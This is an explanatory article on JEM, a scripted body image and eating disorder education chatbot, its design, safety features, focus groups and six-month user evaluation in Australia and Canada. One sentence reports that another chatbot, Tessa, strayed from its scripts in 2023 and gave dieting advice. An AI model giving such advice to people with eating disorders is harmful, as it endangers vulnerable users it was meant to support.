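# The JEM eating disorder education chatbot and its first six-month evaluation in Australia and Canada

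## What the JEM chatbot is and how it works

JEM is a free, anonymous chatbot that teaches people about body image and eating disorders and leads them through short coping exercises. Its makers wrote all its replies in advance. It opened to the public in Australia in January 2023 and in Canada in September 2024. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) evaluated its first six months in each country in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, published in JMIR Human Factors on 20 July 2026. The lead author, the psychologist Gemma Sharp, owns the chatbot. The 230 users who filled in the main survey gave JEM an average satisfaction score of 76 out of 100 in Australia and 79 in Canada, and found it very easy to use. In separate surveys, people rated their feelings before and after an exercise. For the four exercises with enough responses, they reported less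 anxiety and more confidence afterwards, on average. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of that change came from JEM.

### Eating disorders, body image and missing treatment

An eating disorder is a disturbance of eating behaviour that harms a person's physical health and daily life. Anorexia nervosa, the best known, involves severe restriction of food and usually an intense fear of gaining weight. People with bulimia nervosa binge and then try to undo the binge, which people with binge eating disorder do not regularly do. In avoidant/restrictive food intake disorder, a person avoids food for reasons unrelated to weight or shape. "Other specified feeding or eating disorder" is a broad category for serious problems that do not fully fit the other diagnoses. This category and binge eating disorder account for the most cases worldwide, according to *A call for increased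 measurement of eating disorders and disordered eating* (Raffoul, Nicula and colleagues, 2025). Most people with an eating disorder therefore do not match the popular picture of a visibly thin teenage girl with anorexia. Roughly one in four people with anorexia or bulimia are boys or men, and nobody can tell from a person's size whether they are ill, according to NEDIC's *Eating Disorders Facts and Statistics* (2024). NEDIC, the National Eating Disorder Information Centre in Toronto, hosts the Canadian JEM.

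About 1.1 million people in Australia, or 4.45% of the population, had an eating disorder in the financial year 2022–23, according to *Paying the Price, Second Edition* (2024), a report that the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics prepared for the national eating disorder charity Butterfly Foundation. Women were twice as likely as men to have an eating disorder, and 27% of those affected were 19 or younger. The estimate is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because the most recent Australian figures came from a sample of about 5,700 people in one state, South Australia, and Deloitte had to fill the gaps partly with data from abroad.

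Canada is worse off for numbers. Raffoul and colleagues went through the federal health surveys and found a ten-year gap, from 2012 to 2022, in which none of them measured eating disorders among adults. When the surveys did ask about a diagnosis, they gave only anorexia and bulimia as examples, which may well lead people with the commoner disorders to answer no. What circulates in the meantime is a set of estimates that disagree widely:

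- NEDIC puts the number of people affected at any given time between 908,000 and 1.9 million. It took an international range, 2.2% to 4.6%, and applied it to Canada's population.
- Mental Health Research Canada's *Just the Facts* gives about 2.9 million people who report a diagnosis, from an online survey of 10,465 Canadians between July 2024 and May 2025.
- The federal health research agency gives 1.4 million for young people alone, in CIHR's *More than 1.4 million Canadian youth have an eating disorder*.

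These estimates are hard to reconcile. If 1.4 million young Canadians have an eating disorder, NEDIC's upper figure leaves only half a million cases among all other Canadians, yet in Australia most people with an eating disorder are adults. NEDIC's range is probably the safest to quote, mainly because anyone can check the arithmetic, but it is based on the assumption that Canada resembles the countries in the international studies.

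The figures on treatment are much more consistent. Butterfly Foundation cites research suggesting that only 30% of people with an eating disorder seek help. Raffoul and colleagues cite an estimate that 76.8% of people with a diagnosable eating disorder never receive care, and CIHR puts the share of affected young Canadians who get appropriate treatment at 25%. These figures measure different things, but in each case about 70% or more of people do not seek or receive the help in question.

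Money is part of the reason, since people who struggle to hold a job through an episodic illness also struggle to pay for therapy. Another part is that clinicians find eating disorders other than anorexia hard to spot, according to people with lived experience who spoke to Deloitte. People with anorexia make up 4% of Australians with an eating disorder but account for 75% of the health system costs in the Butterfly Foundation's report. Some of that gap must reflect how dangerous anorexia is and how much hospital care it requires, but the report also concludes that access to care for other eating disorders could be better.

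Body image is how a person perceives, thinks and feels about their own body. Unhappiness with it is far more common than any eating disorder. University of Waterloo's *Negative body image among teens is a global issue* (2024) reports that 55% of 21,277 people aged 10 to 17 surveyed in six countries, including Australia and Canada, were dissatisfied with their bodies. Participants looked at eight drawings of bodies and picked the one most like their own and the one they would most like to have. The measure was broad, since it counted anyone who saw themselves as larger or thinner than their ideal as dissatisfied. Butterfly Foundation's *3 in 4 Australian high schoolers want to be thinner* (2025) reports a similar figure from a direct question, with 53.8% of the young Australians surveyed saying they were dissatisfied with how their body looks.

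Body dissatisfaction is many times more common than eating disorders, so it cannot be enough to cause one on its own, but it does raise the risk. Beilharz, Sukunesan and colleagues (2021) call it a major risk factor in *Development of a Positive Body Image Chatbot (KIT) With Young People*. They designed JEM, then called KIT, to help prevent eating disorders as well as to support people who are already unwell. They also intended it for parents, partners and friends.

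The reasons for using a chatbot are mostly practical. It is free and available at any hour, and a person who feels ashamed can read about warning signs without having to speak to anyone. It is not treatment, and Beilharz and colleagues present it as a supplement to ordinary services. NEDIC, which runs a telephone helpline and a live chat with trained staff, tells visitors that JEM does not replace them.

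### A conversation, step by step

Canadian users open JEM by clicking a purple cartoon character in the corner of the screen on NEDIC's website. Australian users do much the same on a separate page, Sharp Group's *Body Image and Eating Disorder Prevention Chatbot JEM®*. Neither version requires an account, a password or a name.

JEM then asks for the user's age. If the user enters an age under 13, JEM tells them to find an adult who can support them while they use it, according to NEDIC's *JEM* FAQ page. JEM cannot check the user's age because the chat is anonymous.

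From here the conversation follows a decision tree, in which each choice leads to further choices. In the 2021 prototype, the first choice was whether users wanted help for themselves or for someone else, and JEM still serves both groups. Much of the tree is psychoeducation, or structured information about a mental health condition and its treatment. JEM covers the types of eating disorder, how common they are, their causes, warning signs and health effects, and how to look for help. In the prototype, users worried about someone else also got more detail on warning signs and routes into treatment, and a section on support for themselves.

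At each step the user can press a button or type a message. Buttons leave little room for misunderstanding because the makers decided beforehand where each one leads. Typed messages are harder to interpret because there are hundreds of ways to ask about warning signs, and the makers cannot list them all. JEM interprets typed messages using Dialogflow, a Google product for building chatbots, and a technique called intent matching, in which software assigns a message to one of a fixed list of meanings, each with its own scripted reply.

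Google calls each of these meanings an "intent". For each intent, a chatbot's makers write sample sentences, known as training phrases, and attach a reply. When a user types a message, Dialogflow looks for the intent whose training phrases fit it best. According to Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, it uses two methods at once, one based on grammar rules and the other on machine learning. The machine learning method can recognise a sentence that resembles the training phrases without repeating them, but it is inaccurate when there are only a few. Dialogflow uses the better of the two results.

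Dialogflow gives each candidate intent a confidence score between 0 (completely uncertain) and 1 (completely certain), and the makers set a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.6 and a user types "how would I know if my sister has a problem". If the intent for warning signs scores 0.8 and the intent for supporting a loved one scores 0.5, Dialogflow selects warning signs and JEM displays the script for that intent. If the same user asks whether an insurer will pay for a dietitian and the best score is 0.3, below the threshold, Dialogflow uses a "fallback" intent, which has its own fixed reply.

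If the makers set the threshold high, JEM will often fail to recognise reasonable questions, but if they set it low, JEM will answer more messages and more often answer the wrong question. They can reduce these errors by adding training phrases. They can also give the fallback intent "negative examples", which are sentences that look like a known question but should not count as one. Google Cloud's *Default intents* describes this option. Some errors will remain, so NEDIC sensibly advises people who prefer typing to stay close to the wording of the on-screen prompts, which suggests that the buttons work better.

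Whichever way the user got there, the reply is a finished piece of content. It may include text, pictures, audio or video.

### The ten exercises

Besides information, JEM offers a menu of ten microinterventions, which are scripted coping exercises that each take under five minutes. The coping skills in the 2021 prototype covered social media, myths about food, comparison with others, beauty ideals, mindfulness, difficult thoughts, difficult emotions, kinder self-talk, enjoyable movement and self-worth. Some of these topics are recognisable in the titles of the current exercises, such as "Managing emotions", "Challenging beauty" and "Feeling worthy".

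The user chooses an exercise, which follows a script with no branches, so everyone sees the same prompts and responses in the same order. Sharp and colleagues count an exercise as complete when the user reaches the last step. Users can repeat an exercise as often as they like.

JEM's fixed order makes it less responsive than a therapist. When someone can't find evidence against a painful thought, a therapist will change course, but JEM moves on to its next line. The advantage is that the makers know exactly what each person who finished an exercise went through, which is useful to researchers and reassuring to clinicians.

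JEM draws on three established approaches. One is cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. Distressed people tend to reason in certain skewed ways, which therapists call cognitive distortions. One distortion is mind reading, or treating a guess about other people's opinions as fact. For example, a girl posts a photograph, a close friend does not react, and she concludes that the friend thinks she looks awful. A CBT exercise would have her name the distortion and then consider other explanations, such as that the friend has not looked at her phone. The aim is a more accurate belief, which should be less distressing.

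Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) teaches people to step back from such thoughts, with little emphasis on whether they are accurate. Its central technique here is cognitive defusion, which weakens a thought's influence by changing how the person relates to it. Someone who keeps thinking "I'm disgusting" might practise saying "I'm having the thought that I'm disgusting". This describes the thought as a mental event without disputing it, and people often find a mental event easier to let pass than a judgement of themselves. The technique can suit thoughts about appearance, where arguing tends to fail because a person can nearly always find another reason to dislike how they look.

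Mindfulness means paying attention to the present moment without judging it. In mindful breathing, a person focuses on the feeling of air moving in and out, notices when their mind has wandered, and brings their attention back without criticising themselves. They will have to bring it back many times in a few minutes, and this is the skill they are practising.

A single exercise can draw on more than one approach. "Managing unhelpful thoughts", for instance, combines strategies from CBT, in which people examine whether a thought is true, and ACT, in which they set that question aside. Many therapists also combine the two.

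These are small parts of much larger treatments. An enhanced form of CBT, the therapy with the strongest evidence across the range of eating disorders, addresses the excessive importance a person attaches to weight and shape, which a chatbot script of a few minutes cannot do. Beilharz and colleagues write that they were highly selective and kept the elements that would work in short, simple conversations. They had some reason for optimism, because earlier studies had linked psychoeducation to small improvements in body image, with larger ones when people combined it with other techniques, and had found that brief online mindfulness training reduces body dissatisfaction. Those studies could not show whether the same techniques still work when a chatbot delivers them in this form.

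### What happens when a user is at risk

No human monitors the chat, and both websites tell users so before they begin. The Australian page directs anyone in an emergency to call 000 or go to the nearest emergency room, and NEDIC's *Hi there! You've found JEM®* lists 9-8-8, Canada's national suicide crisis helpline, which takes calls and texts. Because JEM collects no names, it would also be hard for anyone who did read a worrying message to find the person who wrote it. The safety of a user in crisis therefore depends on JEM showing the right phone number when it is needed and on the user calling it.

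JEM has three mechanisms for that purpose. The simplest is a button labelled "Get Urgent Help Now", which shows 24-hour crisis services in the user's country. The software doesn't have to interpret anything, but the user has to recognise that the situation is urgent and be willing to press the button.

JEM also checks typed messages for signs that a user is at risk. Its makers set up intents for statements about suicide and self-harm, such as a user writing that they wish they were dead. Dialogflow can also pick out particular words or phrases, called entities, within a longer sentence. If a message matches a high-risk intent or contains a high-risk entity, JEM interrupts the conversation and displays the crisis services.

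When JEM cannot match a message to any intent, it sends a fallback reply that says, "I'm just a simple bot so I'm still learning how to respond", suggests using the buttons, and lists crisis contacts. Including the contacts was a good decision because people in despair often write obliquely. If the risk detector misses a message because of its unusual wording, the other intents may well miss it too, and the user will still see a number to call.

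These last two mechanisms can both miss a risky message, because the fallback only helps when the software recognises nothing. A user might write, in one message, that they hate their body and cannot see a way forward. If Dialogflow misses the second half and confidently matches the first half to a script on body image, JEM will respond with that script and neither safeguard will activate. How often this happens is unknown, because Sharp and colleagues report no test of how many risky messages the detector catches or misses. Users reported no adverse events during the study, but an anonymous chat that nobody watches is a poor way to detect them, and Sharp and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their safety assessment.

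NEDIC's version also warns users before potentially sensitive topics. When it cannot find what someone is looking for, it refers them to the centre's helpline or live chat, where a person answers. JEM offers fairly good privacy. It uses no cookies, but Dialogflow runs on servers in the United States, and NEDIC warns that people on a shared computer may be uncomfortable if somebody sees what they are reading.

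### Is JEM artificial intelligence?

JEM uses AI to work out which of its prepared topics a typed message is about, but not to write anything. NEDIC tells Canadian users who ask that the chatbot matches typed responses with existing prompts and cannot come up with responses of its own. The machine learning in Dialogflow works rather like a receptionist who listens to a question and hands over one of a few dozen leaflets. The receptionist may pick the wrong leaflet but does not change its text.

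This makes JEM a rule-based chatbot, which can only give answers its makers wrote in advance. A generative chatbot, such as ChatGPT, composes new answers, which usually only the user reads. It does this with a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of the text it is given.

A rule-based design is attractive for an eating disorder chatbot because an expert can review every sentence JEM is able to produce and remove anything that might encourage dieting or invite comparison. Its makers can also check all of its content against a clinical standard. The Australian page states that the conversations follow the eating disorder guideline of the RANZCP, the professional college of psychiatrists in Australia and New Zealand. Reviewers can be sure that users will see only approved text, but only while the software stays within its scripts.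 In 2023, Tessa, an American eating disorder chatbot, departed from its scripts and gave dieting advice.

JEM's rule-based design prevents it from inventing content, but approved text can still harm a user it doesn't suit. For example, a cheerful script about enjoyable movement could be fine for most users but quite wrong for someone who exercises compulsively, and JEM has little way of telling them apart.

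The main drawback of JEM's design is inflexibility, though somebody also has to write and update each script by hand. JEM cannot combine two topics when a user's situation involves both, rephrase an explanation that someone did not understand, or answer a reasonable question that its makers did not foresee. A generative chatbot can easily do all three. It can also respond to the particular fear in a message, use what the user wrote earlier, and continue for as long as the user wants. However, its makers can influence but not fully control its answers through training, instructions and filters. They can test samples, but they cannot read every answer in advance because the chatbot writes each one during the conversation. It may also give two people different replies to the same question.

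Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that users increasingly expect more natural conversation, and they suggest that future versions of JEM could combine rule-based safety limits with a controlled generative or retrieval-based component. A retrieval-based component searches a store of existing passages and shows the most relevant one, so the experts could still check everything a user might read. They could not do this with a generative component, even under tight limits, because it writes new text.

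## Focus groups and adaptation for Canada

Both experts and focus groups reviewed JEM's scripts before the public could use them. In October 2020, when the chatbot was still called KIT, Beilharz and colleagues showed a prototype to 25 Australians in six focus groups, which are small group discussions led by a researcher.

The idea for the chatbot dated from 2018, when Sharp was teaching her therapy clients skills such as self-compassion to help them cope with social media. Sharp recalls in the Butterfly Foundation's *KIT the Chatbot's First Year of Life* that one client told her the skills were useful, but that she didn't think of them while looking at "perfect" bodies online and feeling bad about her own. Sharp decided that people needed support online, at the moment they felt bad. A team from Monash and Swinburne universities began work with the Butterfly Foundation in 2019, and a chatbot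 company, Proxima, built the prototype. Before the focus groups, the team held online forums with young people and parents, who helped shorten the dialogue and plan the decision tree and the cartoon character.

### What people thought of the prototype

Beilharz and colleagues recruited 25 participants through advertisements on the Butterfly Foundation's social media pages. Seventeen were aged 13 to 18 and had lived experience of body image concerns, an eating disorder or both. Ten of these young people were female, five were male, one was gender diverse and one was transgender. The other eight participants were parents or carers of people with similar experience. The young people met in four groups and the parents and carers in two, all on Zoom, for 75 minutes on average. Each participant received a $30 gift voucher. Sharp and Beilharz, both clinical psychologists, led the discussions. Beilharz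 then labelled the comments in the transcripts by subject and grouped them into three themes: the character and its design, the presentation of the content, and the flow of the conversation.

Participants liked the chatbot's character, KIT, which was a head with arms and no body. The makers left out the body because people with eating disorders often compare their own body with any other they see. Participants understood this without much prompting. Parents in particular worried about comparison, and one comment was "the less body parts the better". KIT also had no gender, and a gender diverse 17-year-old "felt seen by this little character drawing". Young people wanted drawings of KIT to appear among the messages so that it felt like talking to "someone", even though they knew it was a machine.

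Participants had more complaints about the text. They thought the information was good, but the prototype delivered it in long blocks, which a 15-year-old said could be overwhelming. They asked for several short messages instead of one long one, with emojis as bullet points and a "click for more" button. Beilharz and colleagues note that most users in earlier research on mental health chatbots had the opposite complaint, that the conversations were too short or shallow. They suggest the difference comes from KIT's focus on information. This seems plausible, since someone looking for warning signs wants to find them quickly, while someone who wants to be heard may want a longer conversation.

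Participants also found the tone too formal and asked for supportive remarks, such as telling users that KIT was glad they had reached out. However, Sharp (2025) writes in *Perceived Barriers and Facilitators of Use of Artificial Intelligence* that users find a chatbot's expressions of empathy, such as "I know how you feel", inauthentic. They prefer factual remarks that still reassure them, such as that many people find the first step hard.

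Most participants were happy to use buttons, which the prototype already relied on. A 17-year-old said it can be hard to describe what you are feeling and what you want to know, and others thought buttons would help people who have difficulty with language. But some young people got "decision fatigue" when too many buttons appeared at once, and suggested grouping them into categories.

### Where parents and young people disagreed

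Parents tended to arrive with a particular question, so they wanted to be able to type it as well as use the buttons. Some young people also thought typing would be useful, but participants in both the parent and youth groups had used chatbots that failed to understand them. Parents also wanted the topics reordered, with warning signs and ways to help their child first.

The young people and parents had a larger disagreement about what the chatbot was for. The young people mostly understood its limits, while several parents hoped it would provide something closer to an assessment. One mother had looked for a survey that would tell her about her son: "I just want to know if he's okay." Another parent wanted step-by-step instructions for taking a child to the doctor. The researchers had to explain that KIT offered education and coping skills and could not judge an individual case. Parents said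 it would help if KIT made its limits clear from the start.

The two groups also differed over tone. Young people preferred casual language, whereas parents warned against softening the facts about illnesses that can kill. This was mainly a difference of emphasis, since everyone wanted accurate, supportive content, but a single script has to suit both groups.

On typing, the parents eventually got what they wanted. KIT went public as a button-based chatbot, and JEM now accepts typed messages too.

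### What the focus groups could show

Twenty-five focus group participants are enough to reveal that a block of text is off-putting or that parents expect a diagnosis. The main reason to hold focus groups is to find such problems before release, since developers who know their product well easily miss them. Beilharz and colleagues say they used the feedback to improve KIT's layout, content and navigation.

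The focus groups could not show whether KIT helps anyone, because the researchers did not measure what participants knew or how they felt before and after using it, or follow up to see whether they looked for treatment. Beilharz and colleagues accept this, and claim only preliminary evidence that people would find KIT acceptable.

Even that support has weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Sharp and Beilharz ran the groups, so participants were giving their opinions to two of the chatbot's designers. The psychologists encouraged honesty and heard criticism, but some participants may still have been more positive out of politeness. A few were also judging a chatbot they had helped shape in the earlier forums. The sample was small and mostly white, although it covered all regions of Australia and included a mix of genders.

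Recruiting through the Butterfly Foundation's pages was also a problem, because people who see advertisements there have often already found an eating disorder charity. Sharp hoped that KIT would reach the majority who never seek treatment, and they might find the same chatbot confusing or not think it was meant for them.

### From KIT to JEM

KIT opened to the public on 18 November 2020 on the Butterfly Foundation's website and in Facebook Messenger (Butterfly Foundation, *Meet KIT*, 2020). This was at most five weeks after the last focus group, so the team had time to rewrite messages but not to run a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to an intervention or a comparison group.

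Sharp and colleagues explain that they skipped a trial because of the COVID-19 pandemic, when demand for support was high and many health projects went ahead faster than usual. The Butterfly Foundation's helpline manager reported a huge increase in demand at launch. Releasing JEM early was defensible because its text was fixed and written by experts. The pandemic explains the later years much less well, and JEM still had no randomised trial behind it when the evaluation appeared in July 2026. In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) write that the evidence for any chatbot, including a rule-based one, needs to be robust. They recommend comparing the chatbot with one that gives advice on another subject. Sharp's team has since run a randomised trial of a different chatbot, ED ESSI, which supports people waiting for treatment.

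KIT reached more than 10,000 people in six months, according to Monash Lens' *Changing the chatter on body image with the help of a chatbot* (2021), and 20,000 in its first year. Over that year, KIT and its users exchanged about 111,000 messages, or between five and six per person. That count includes KIT's own messages, so many of the conversations must have been very short. Monash Lens reports that Sharp was thrilled that so many people were using and benefiting from KIT, but these figures measure only use.

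Sharp was also pleased by the diversity of the users, some of whom came from groups that do not traditionally seek support. But in an interview for Seriously Social's *Chatbots and body image*, she said that fewer than 2% of the pilot chatbot's users identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, although limited research suggests that these communities have a higher risk of eating disorders.

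On KIT's first birthday, Sharp promised a "version 2.0" for 2022 with more interactive conversation and more advanced AI. The chatbot was still called KIT in February 2022, when Monash University's *Congratulations to Dr Gemma Sharp on best paper award!* (2022) reported a prize for the focus group paper. The new version launched as JEM in January 2023. Its makers had moved it from Proxima's software, Iris, to Google Dialogflow, and from the Butterfly Foundation's website to a Monash University web page.

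JEM's release in January 2023 was therefore a relaunch. Sharp, Torous and West call JEM the current version of KIT, and Sharp wrote in 2025 that versions of the chatbot had been freely accessible since 2020. KIT was open to anyone from its first day, and the Butterfly Foundation's announcement invited people to have a chat, although Equity Trustees' *How Artificial Intelligence is helping doctors treat patients with eating disorders* (2024) describes KIT as a trial.

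Sharp and colleagues studied what they call JEM's first six months in each country, partly so that the chatbot would be equally new to Australians and Canadians. It was new in Canada, but at least 20,000 people in Australia had already used its predecessor, KIT. Some of them may have come back in 2023, and those who disliked it were presumably less likely to return, which could have raised the Australian ratings slightly. Because the chatbot is anonymous, nobody can count the returning users.

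JEM also seems to have lost some of its audience after the relaunch. Dialogflow recorded 6,862 sessions in Australia in those six months. A session is one conversation, and one person may have several, so JEM probably reached far fewer people than the 10,000 or more who used KIT in its first six months. A likely reason is that the chatbot had moved off a national charity's website, although the pandemic had also eased by then.

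### The Canadian version

Rising demand gave NEDIC, part of the Toronto hospital group University Health Network (UHN), its own reason to want a chatbot. Before the pandemic, its helpline and live chat served about 3,500 people a year. The number rose to 5,000 in 2020, and UHN Foundation's *UHN’s eating disorder helpline answers increased demand* (2021) reported a forecast of more than 7,000 for 2021. Demand later eased but stayed high, at more than 6,400 people in the latest yearly count, according to UHN Foundation's *Forty years of support, connection and hope* (2026).

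UHN has also reported that calls and chats rose by 250% during the pandemic, a much steeper increase than these figures imply. The two may be compatible, because one person can call or chat many times. The number of people is a better measure of how many Canadians sought help than the number of contacts, which better reflects staff workload.

Another argument for the chatbot was that it is available when NEDIC's helpline is closed. When JEM arrived, the helpline was open for 66 of the week's 168 hours, and UHN pointed out that 40% of traffic came in the evenings and at weekends. But NEDIC's staff already worked four evenings a week and on weekend afternoons, so the 40% figure supports a chatbot less than it seems to. It shows that many people want help outside office hours, but not how many want it when the helpline is closed, such as at two in the morning.

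Perhaps the best argument for JEM is that it suits how some people prefer to seek help, rather than the hours it is available. Two-thirds of the people who contacted NEDIC already preferred chat to the telephone, and NEDIC's staff knew that some people were not ready to speak to a person. Others wanted to find information themselves on NEDIC's website, which had grown large. NEDIC (2024) therefore presented JEM mainly as an easier way to find its most popular resources. This purpose is more modest than Sharp's original aim of supporting people while they scroll through social media, and a rule-based chatbot is well suited to it.

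NEDIC heard about JEM through its contacts with similar organisations abroad and became the first to adapt it for another country. It removed Australian expressions and added new images. Isabel Legault, a senior member of its support staff, re-recorded the videos that teach coping skills. Otherwise, Sharp and colleagues report no major differences in content or technology. A $2 million gift from the Slaight Family Foundation supported a wider expansion of NEDIC's services that included JEM. Sharp has declared that she receives funds for licensing chatbots to non-profit organisations, but did not name them.

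Neither UHN nor Sharp and colleagues mention new focus groups with Canadians. The two countries are probably similar enough for most of the Australian feedback to apply, and NEDIC's staff know their clients well. Still, staff can spot an unfamiliar expression more easily than they can predict how a 15-year-old in Winnipeg will react to a script. NEDIC reports that JEM passed an outside assessment under the Mental Health Commission of Canada's framework for mental health apps. Such an assessment can give some reassurance about quality but does not replace a trial of whether the chatbot works.

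NEDIC released JEM without publicity in September 2024 and publicised it on 4 November. Sharp and colleagues count the six-month Canadian evaluation period from September, so for about the first two months most users probably came across JEM by chance on NEDIC's website.

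## The survey of 230 users

During JEM's first six months in each country, users could select "Provide Feedback" from its menu to open a questionnaire on the survey website Qualtrics. Sharp and colleagues collected 122 completed questionnaires in Australia between January and June 2023, and 108 in Canada between September 2024 and March 2025. The respondents were aged 13 to 64. JEM's satisfaction and usability scores come from these questionnaires, while the ratings around the exercises come from separate surveys.

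### How the survey worked

Users could ignore the survey and carry on chatting. The researchers did not contact anyone directly or pay anyone for answering, and respondents did not give their names. Qualtrics used cookies to limit repeat submissions, but a few people may still have answered twice.

Respondents first gave their age, gender and ethnicity, and said whether they belonged to the LGBTIQA+ community. They then gave their reasons for using JEM and said whether they had found the information they wanted and whether they intended to seek further support. Next, they rated their satisfaction on a slider from 0 to 100 and could explain the rating in writing. They finished with the System Usability Scale (SUS), a standard set of ten statements that gives a usability score from 0 to 100. JEM's SUS score is much easier to compare with another chatbot's than its satisfaction score is, because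 Sharp and colleagues wrote the satisfaction question for their own study and did not intend it as a stand-alone measure.

Everyone read a description of the study and pressed a button to consent. People aged 16 or over could decide for themselves, but those aged 13 to 15 also had to confirm online that a parent or guardian had agreed. Monash University's ethics committee considered this proportionate because the survey was anonymous and low-risk. Checking the confirmation would have required personal details that the researchers wanted to avoid collecting. The rule may also have influenced which teenagers answered. A 14-year-old who was hiding an eating problem from their parents had to tell them, falsely confirm that they had agreed, or take the easiest option and skip the survey.

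### Who answered, and why they used JEM

The main results were very similar in the two countries:

| | Australia (122 people) | Canada (108 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age (range) | 21.0 (13–64) | 22.8 (14–43) |
| Girls or women | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| Non-binary people | 11.5% | 11.1% |
| Boys or men | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Thought they might have an eating disorder | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| Had trouble finding information elsewhere | 26.2% | 26.9% |
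| Were curious about the chatbot | 23.8% | 25.0% |
| Found the information they wanted | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Intended to seek further support | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| Average satisfaction (standard deviation) | 76.1 (22.7) | 78.8 (14.3) |
| Average SUS score (standard deviation) | 86.5 (16.9) | 89.5 (11.6) |

Sharp and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the countries on any of these measures.

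The Australian respondents had an average age of 21, with a standard deviation of 12 years, and the youngest was 13. A large share must therefore have been teenagers, with a smaller number of much older people raising the average.

Only 13 of the 230 respondents were boys or men, far below their share of people with eating disorders. Either few boys and men use JEM, or few male users answer surveys. Thirteen people are too few to show whether JEM suits boys and men. Ethnic representation is also hard to judge. About a quarter of the Australians described themselves as culturally and linguistically diverse, and three-quarters of the Canadians were white. The published figures do not show how many Australian respondents were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, although KIT had reached few people from those communities.

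Of the 230 users surveyed, 132 (57%) used JEM because they thought they might have an eating disorder. This is encouraging because the chatbot's makers wanted to reach people who may be ill and have not yet found help. However, JEM cannot assess whether someone has an eating disorder. The researchers did not ask about symptoms or diagnoses, so it is not known how many of the 132 had one.

Avoiding other people was a less common reason for using JEM than the usual argument for chatbots might suggest. Only 11% of respondents said they used it because chatbots do not judge, and 8% because they were not ready to speak to a real person. Respondents could choose several reasons, but most seem to have chosen just one, so these figures may leave out people for whom shame was a secondary reason. More than a quarter had struggled to find information elsewhere, which fits NEDIC's modest aim of making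 its resources easier to find.

None of the published reasons is about worry for someone else, even though JEM is also for parents, partners and friends. Probably few of the respondents were parents, particularly in Canada, where the oldest was 43. The survey therefore gives little idea of whether the current version satisfies parents, who had wanted several changes to the prototype.

### Satisfaction

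Of the 230 respondents, 212 said they had found the information they were looking for, a good result for a chatbot with a fixed set of answers. However, the question allowed only a yes or a no, so respondents who had found half of what they wanted could not say so.

Australian and Canadian users were about equally satisfied with JEM on average, but the Australians' ratings varied more. They ranged from 20 to 100, compared with 30 to 100 in Canada. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically fall from the average, was also much larger in Australia. A rating one standard deviation below the average was 53 in Australia and about 65 in Canada. The Australians' wider age range may be part of the reason, since the same scripts had to suit users aged 13 to 64.

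### How the SUS works

The SUS dates from the mid-1980s, when the computer company DEC wanted a quick way to measure what people thought of its office software. John Brooke, who invented the scale, recalls in *SUS* that he needed something people would be willing to fill in after half an hour of frustrating tasks. His team tested 50 statements on one program that was easy to use and one that was almost impossible to use, and kept ten.

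Five of the statements are positive, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and five are negative, such as one about unnecessary complexity. The two kinds alternate so that people have to read each one. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researcher then calculates the score:

- For each positive statement, subtract 1 from the rating.
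- For each negative statement, subtract the rating from 5.
- Add up the ten results, each of which is between 0 and 4, and multiply the total by 2.5.

A user who agreed with all five positive statements (a rating of 4) and strongly disagreed with all five negative ones (a rating of 1) would score 87.5. Each positive statement would earn 3 points and each negative one 4, for a total of 35, which is multiplied by 2.5. This score is between JEM's Australian and Canadian averages, so on a typical statement the average respondent was about halfway between mild and strong approval.

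The score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage. Brooke multiplied the total by 2.5 because managers found that range easier to understand, and he calls this a marketing decision. Someone who gives the neutral answer to every statement scores 50, but most products score higher. *Determining What Individual SUS Scores Mean* (Bangor, Kortum and Miller, 2009) reports an average of about 70 across nearly 3,500 questionnaires. A quarter of its 273 studies had an average above 77.8, and JEM would be in that top quarter.

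Sharp and colleagues describe JEM's usability as "excellent". Bentley University's *what every client should know about sus scores* points out that Brooke gave no guidance on which scores were good or bad. The label comes from Bangor and colleagues, who asked 964 people to fill in the SUS for products such as websites and mobile phones and then to choose one of seven descriptions. The average SUS score was 71.4 among people who chose "good", 85.5 among those who chose "excellent" and 90.9 among those who chose "best imaginable".

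JEM's average is therefore about as high as the scores people gave to other products that they called excellent, although JEM's own users did not choose that word. Some researchers now treat 85 as the minimum for "excellent", as in *Usability and Quality of UCISAB, a Clinical Decision Support System* (2026). The Australian average is only just above 85, with a margin of error of about three points either way for its 122 respondents.

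### Is JEM really that easy to use?

JEM also scores well against other health apps. *System Usability Scale Benchmarking for Digital Health Apps* (Hyzy, Bond and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 76.6 across 117 published SUS scores, or 68 without fitness apps, which scored unusually well. Researchers are more likely to publish good scores than bad ones, so the true average for health apps may be lower. JEM's score is even higher than the average of 81 for the ten most popular mobile apps, reported in *Usability, adherence and efficacy of coach-augmented dHealth cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia* (2026).

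The score is surely high partly because JEM is simple. Pressing a button marked with a topic takes very little skill, and the focus groups had already helped to remove some obstacles. But the way people came to answer the questionnaire probably also raised the score. In the studies by Bangor and colleagues, participants filled in the SUS after trying a set of typical tasks, whether or not the tasks had gone well. JEM's respondents had to find and choose the feedback option in the chat. Someone who could not work out how to use JEM would probably have closed the window, so their low score would be missing from the average.

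A high SUS score is also limited evidence that users succeeded with a product. Bangor and colleagues noticed that some people gave a product a good score after failing to complete their tasks, and Brooke reports only a modest link between SUS scores and performance. The ten statements are about ease and confidence, so a user could find JEM easy to use and still misunderstand its information about warning signs. Sharp and colleagues did not test what users had learned.

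### The written comments

Only 28 people, 16 in Australia and 12 in Canada, explained their satisfaction rating in writing. Sharp and colleagues sorted the comments by theme, and one comment could count towards several. Eighteen people mentioned helpful information and 16 mentioned ease of use. Seven found the JEM character fun or cute, which fits with the focus groups, where young people had asked to see more of it. Six Australians preferred a chatbot to a helpline, and four Canadians liked the friendly tone.

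Very few users complained. Two Australians found it difficult to get the information they wanted, and one Canadian thought the conversation was aimed at too young an audience. The Canadian's comment is similar to some of the disagreement over tone in the focus groups, although one person's opinion is weak evidence.

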